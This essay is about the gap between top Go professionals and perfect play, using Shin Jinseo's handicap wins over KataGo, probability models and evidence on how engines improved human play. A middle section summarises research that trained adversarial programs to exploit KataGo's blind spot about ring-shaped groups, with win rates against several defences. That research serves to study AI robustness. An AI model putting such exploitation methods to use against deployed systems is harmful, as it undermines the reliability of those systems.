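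This suggests that two stones don't make the game easy, but the other terms may still have mattered. The games against FineArt gave each side a minute per move. In Seoul, KataGo had a third of that, and Shin had several times as much. Shin is also well ahead of every other human player, so we would expect him to do better than most of FineArt's opponents under any terms. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the time advantage was meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. That made the contest fair but less useful as a measurement, because a close result partly reflects how well the organisers balanced the terms.

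### How much three games can show

If Shin has the same probability *p* of winning each game on these terms, the probability that he wins at least two out of three is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* were 10%, the usual rate for professionals against FineArt, this would be about 3%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that Shin's chance of winning each game in Seoul was better than 10%.

Three games are too few to estimate precisely Shin's chance of beating KataGo with two stones. He would win at least two of three about 16% of the time if his chance in each game were 25%, and 84% of the time if it were 75%. A 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning a game runs from about 9% to 99%. If each additional stone multiplies the odds of winning by five, a player who wins 25% of games with two stones needs about 2.7 stones for an even chance, and one who wins 75% needs about 1.3.

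The margins give some further information, and 11.5 points is nearly the value of a whole stone. But they range from a win by 11.5 points to a resignation, so their average is not very reliable either. Shin also changed his approach after the first game, so the games were not repetitions of the same experiment. He might do better in a longer series now that he knows what works, unless the organisers make KataGo harder to play against.

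Hong Beom-jun, chief executive of one of the sponsors, announced that the event would return next year and that the organisers were working to make it more even, according to Live in the Future. Morse had heard at the US Go Congress that they hope to hold a match every year between KataGo and the top-ranked player at the time. He expects that Shin will again have two stones next year, but that KataGo may use its handicap mode and calculate during his turns. If Shin wins again, the match after that could be a game without stones or komi, with both features off again. That would reduce his starting lead from about 18.5 points to about 7.

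## What the gap says about room above human expertise

If a top professional needs two to four stones against God, that suggests Go has little headroom, measured in stones, between the best human performance and the best possible. But a player who is a few stones weaker than their opponent still loses nearly every even game, so human experts could be close to perfect play and still have little chance of winning against a player who is a few stones closer.

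### Few stones, hardly any wins

Measured in amateur ranks, the best professionals seem close to perfect play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) lists human ranks from 30 kyu for beginners up to 7 dan, with the professional grades above that. That range spans 36 ranks, or about 36 stones. If God is three stones stronger than the best professionals, those professionals have covered more than nine-tenths of the distance from beginner to perfect play.

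The gap looks very different when measured by the professional's chance of winning an even game. A professional who needs *n* stones is *n* − ½ free moves weaker than God. If each free move multiplies the odds of winning by *r*, the professional wins an even game with probability 1 / (1 + *r*^(*n* − ½)).

| Stones needed against God | Wins if a stone is worth odds of 2 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
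| Two | 26% | 8% | 4% |
| Three | 15% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Four | 8% | 0.4% | 0.07% |

The first column of odds fits amateurs, and the other two are more plausible for professionals. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins provide a rough check. If professionals had an 8% chance of winning each game, they would lose 60 in a row less than 1% of the time. With a 2% chance, it would happen about a third of the time.

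Ke Jie seems to have had this kind of gap in mind after his own defeat. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as going so far as to say that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", which is an exaggeration if the gap is measured in stones.

Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar claim about machines in general in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, arguing that an AI is "either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you". He joked that programs had been level with the best Go players for one week in late January. That is roughly right for even games, but ten years later the best human, given two stones, could still beat a leading engine.

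### Why a stone counts for more near the ceiling

A 14-point lead from a handicap stone wins more games when the players' errors vary less. Suppose Black has this lead over an equally strong opponent, and both players' errors then shift the margin at random. If the standard deviation of that shift is 28 points, Black wins 69% of games. With a standard deviation of 14 points Black wins 84%, and with 7 points 98%. Perfect players make no errors, so between them a half-point lead wins every game.

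As players approach perfect play, fewer stones separate them from God, but each stone has a larger effect on who wins. A professional who halved both his average loss of points and its variation would halve the gap, but by this model he would win even games against God as rarely as before.

If God never errs, a human can beat him in an even game only by having the favourable colour and not losing a single point. If a professional makes an average of five errors a game that lose points, and they occur independently, the professional will play a flawless game *e*⁻⁵ of the time, or 0.7%. For an even chance of a flawless game, the average would have to fall to about 0.7 errors. Shin Jinseo played extraordinarily well in his third game against KataGo, but he lost a net 7 points, which would have been enough to lose an even game.

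### KataGo's supposed lead

Even so, Shin's two wins surprised people who had good reasons to think KataGo was far beyond any human. KataGo belongs to a later generation than AlphaGo Zero, which was already far stronger than the AlphaGo version that defeated Lee Sedol. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the engine ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals, and that KataGo overtook ELF early in its training. By 2022 KataGo had trained with about 30 times as much computation as it had needed to overtake ELF.

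Ratings make the result look very unlikely. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and no human a rating above 3,900, a gap of at least 1,285 points. Among AlphaGo versions, a stone was worth 370 points. At that rate, Shin's 1½ free moves would make up 555 points of the gap. He would then win 1.5% of games against AlphaGo Zero, and he would win at least two games out of three in about one match in 1,500.

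The ratings are probably the weakest part of the argument. According to the same paper, only games against other programs can establish a rating that high. In those games, a lead of a few points on the board can produce a large rating gap.

KataGo's small size is a reason to doubt that it plays as well as God, but it doesn't explain why Shin did so much better than the professionals who took two stones from FineArt. His extra time and KataGo's settings are more likely causes. KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte, while the largest language models of 2026 probably use about a trillion parameters at a time. A bigger network, trained properly, would presumably play better, but Go may not need anything like that size. Specialised networks with around a hundred million parameters can already outperform the best physics-based weather models.

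Nate Morse thinks little room remains above KataGo because the top engines can barely beat each other, though this is weak evidence if they share the same misjudgements. He told Lantz that KataGo is within one full stone of perfect play, about 14 points, and that he would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi from it over a whole game. He is less sure of the second figure. He also specified a perfect player who does not know what KataGo gets wrong, and that condition matters a great deal.

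### Errors that people can and can't see

During Lee's match with AlphaGo, Yudkowsky wrote that the program did not play "God's Hand", the best possible move, but that human professionals could not detect where its moves fell short. He compared this to share prices, which are sometimes wrong, though an ordinary observer can't predict whether they are too high or too low. If a professional prefers one move and AlphaGo plays another, we should conclude that the professional misjudged something.

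Morse, for example, was studying a game that KataGo played against itself when he found a clever move that he thought it had overlooked about 50 moves earlier. The engine's figures showed that it had considered the move and played into it anyway, because that was the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point.

AlphaGo lost the fourth game before Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the Future of Life Institute's website, and he added that the loss partly invalidated his argument. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" and that people might be able to exploit mostly superhuman programs for longer than he had thought.

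Wang and colleagues found such bugs in KataGo by training other programs, called adversaries, in games against a fixed copy of it. Their best adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 playouts a move, a setting at which they consider KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million playouts a move, which can take over an hour. It exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups. KataGo typically put its winning chances above 99% until shortly before it lost such a group. The adversary was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it.

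Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the adversary's games. The team's page *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

Pelrine's result against KataGo does not mean he is nine stones stronger. Handicap stones measure strength only when the player who wins a matchup also does better against everyone else, and here an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the amateur in a normal game. The result still matters because a God who exploits weaknesses could have given that version of KataGo nine stones, even if a God who merely played perfectly could have given it only one.

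We don't know whether a human professional has a weakness of that size. The adversary needed thousands of days of processor time against an opponent that never learned from its losses, and nobody can play Shin millions of times without Shin learning from the games. Humans easily avoid the blunders that KataGo made, so professionals may well be harder to exploit. But we can't establish this from their ordinary games against engines, because those engines weren't trained to find one person's weaknesses.

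Yudkowsky's point partly holds. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these flaws before an algorithm found them. Once people had seen the trick, they could repeat it. Professionals sometimes identify smaller errors too. According to Morse, Shin has said in commentaries on his own games that a move KataGo recommended was wrong and another was correct.

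### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from the kind of position it misjudged. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 playouts.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but new ones could still beat it.

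| Defence | KataGo's playouts per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation used for the defended engine. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 playouts.

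The last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. The same kind of attack beat the transformer, so the network type was not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, because an engine that plays only against itself may never learn to handle positions that neither copy would choose.

There is reason to be cautious about Morse's view that the flaw is now largely fixed. Earlier repairs also looked successful until somebody trained a new adversary, and the newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Morse also believes that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for humans to understand.

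### What professionals learned after AlphaGo

Engines also made it possible to measure how much room for improvement human players had left. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, an engine compared the player's winning chances after that move with their chances after the engine's preferred move. The comparison used 58 billion simulated positions.

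The quality of the moves showed no lasting improvement for 66 years, then began to rise in 2016, the year of Lee's defeat. According to a news report reproduced in the forum discussion *AI makes humans better*, the study's quality index fell in some of the earlier years but averaged 0.7 between 2018 and 2021. The share of games with innovative play rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018.

An engine did the grading, so players could raise their scores just by copying engines, and some of the improvement did come from copying. But players also came up with moves that nobody had played before, and after 2016 new moves tended to be good. Copying a stronger player's moves is also a real improvement if you can handle the positions that follow.

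Other evidence suggests that access to engines caused the rise. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The same paper reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which decision quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free engine's release in 2017, and the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

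Professionals could have played better decades earlier, with the same brains and the same time on the clock, if a stronger player had told them which moves were good. Competition didn't reveal their shared misjudgements, because nobody loses games by a mistake that everyone makes. A long plateau among the world's best experts can therefore be mistaken for the limit of human ability.

The plateau may not have been completely flat. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves slowly came to match those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero more often. Agreement rose steeply after 2017. Professionals had been improving before then, but much more slowly than they could have.

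The professionals who reportedly placed themselves three stones from God had never trained with a strong engine. If Shin needs two or three stones today, they probably needed more. None of these studies gives the improvement in stones, so we can't say how many more.

### A ceiling for chess

In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan put the "rating of God" in chess at no more than 3500 to 3600. He plotted players' ratings against the size of their errors and extended the line to zero error. The fit is very close, so he thinks even weaker players' games determine the endpoint well.

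Regan acknowledged that many people consider his figure low. He defended it by supposing that slightly randomised versions of the best engines could score 10 to 15% against any opponent. The top engine was rated 3226 on his preferred list, and a player who concedes 10 to 15% is about 300 to 380 points stronger, which puts God at 3500 to 3600. But another list had three engines above 3400, and the same reasoning would put God above 3700 there. Regan also equated his percentages with drawing two or three games in every 20. A draw counts as half a win, so that is a score of only 5 to 7.5%, which would put God at about 3650 to 3750 even on his preferred list.

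He attributed the smaller rating gap in chess to draws. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, while its chess counterpart, AlphaZero, was less than 700 points above the best human chess players. A chess player can make small errors and still draw, but Go has no draws, so losing a single point can lose the game. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that humans understand chess better than Go. Even so, a player 700 points behind can expect to score under 2%.

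### Fields without a fixed board

Go is an unusual field of expertise because the board is fixed and every position has a definite best result. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses AlphaGo to examine what changes when these conditions don't hold. A program can simulate Go perfectly, so it can practise against itself without outside data, but it can simulate a conversation only as well as it already understands people, and it needs outside data to find its mistakes. Sotala doesn't consider this a severe obstacle, because people have recorded so much of their social life online.

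A more basic objection is that much of the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help. Small uncertainties grow over time, and predicting a little further ahead can take exponentially more data and computation. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. The size of the birth canal and the energy needs of the brain limit human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if the benefits of more intelligence ran out at the same point.

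His evidence from outside games is a forecasting tournament on world events. After one year, the best forecasters had an error score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants and 0.5 for guessing. The best forecasters also outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This shows that there is room above most experts, but not that there is room above the best humans.

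Sotala also stresses feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters find out quickly whether they were right and become very good, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers often don't find out, and long experience helps them much less. Go players get some of the best feedback of any profession, since every game ends in a win or a loss, but they still went decades without making improvements that were possible.

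Yudkowsky expects more room above human expertise in fields richer than Go. Go has rigid rules that we fully understand, which limits how much a superhuman move can surprise us. He gives the example of someone from the 11th century who sees the plans for an air conditioner. That person wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. The example shows that solutions can exist beyond what experts can recognise, but not how many remain in any particular field today.

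*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* called games a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems, and direct evidence from other fields was still scarce at the time. The lesson about blind spots may apply to other fields more easily. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easiest places to build an engine without blind spots. The engines are far stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent who is trying to win.
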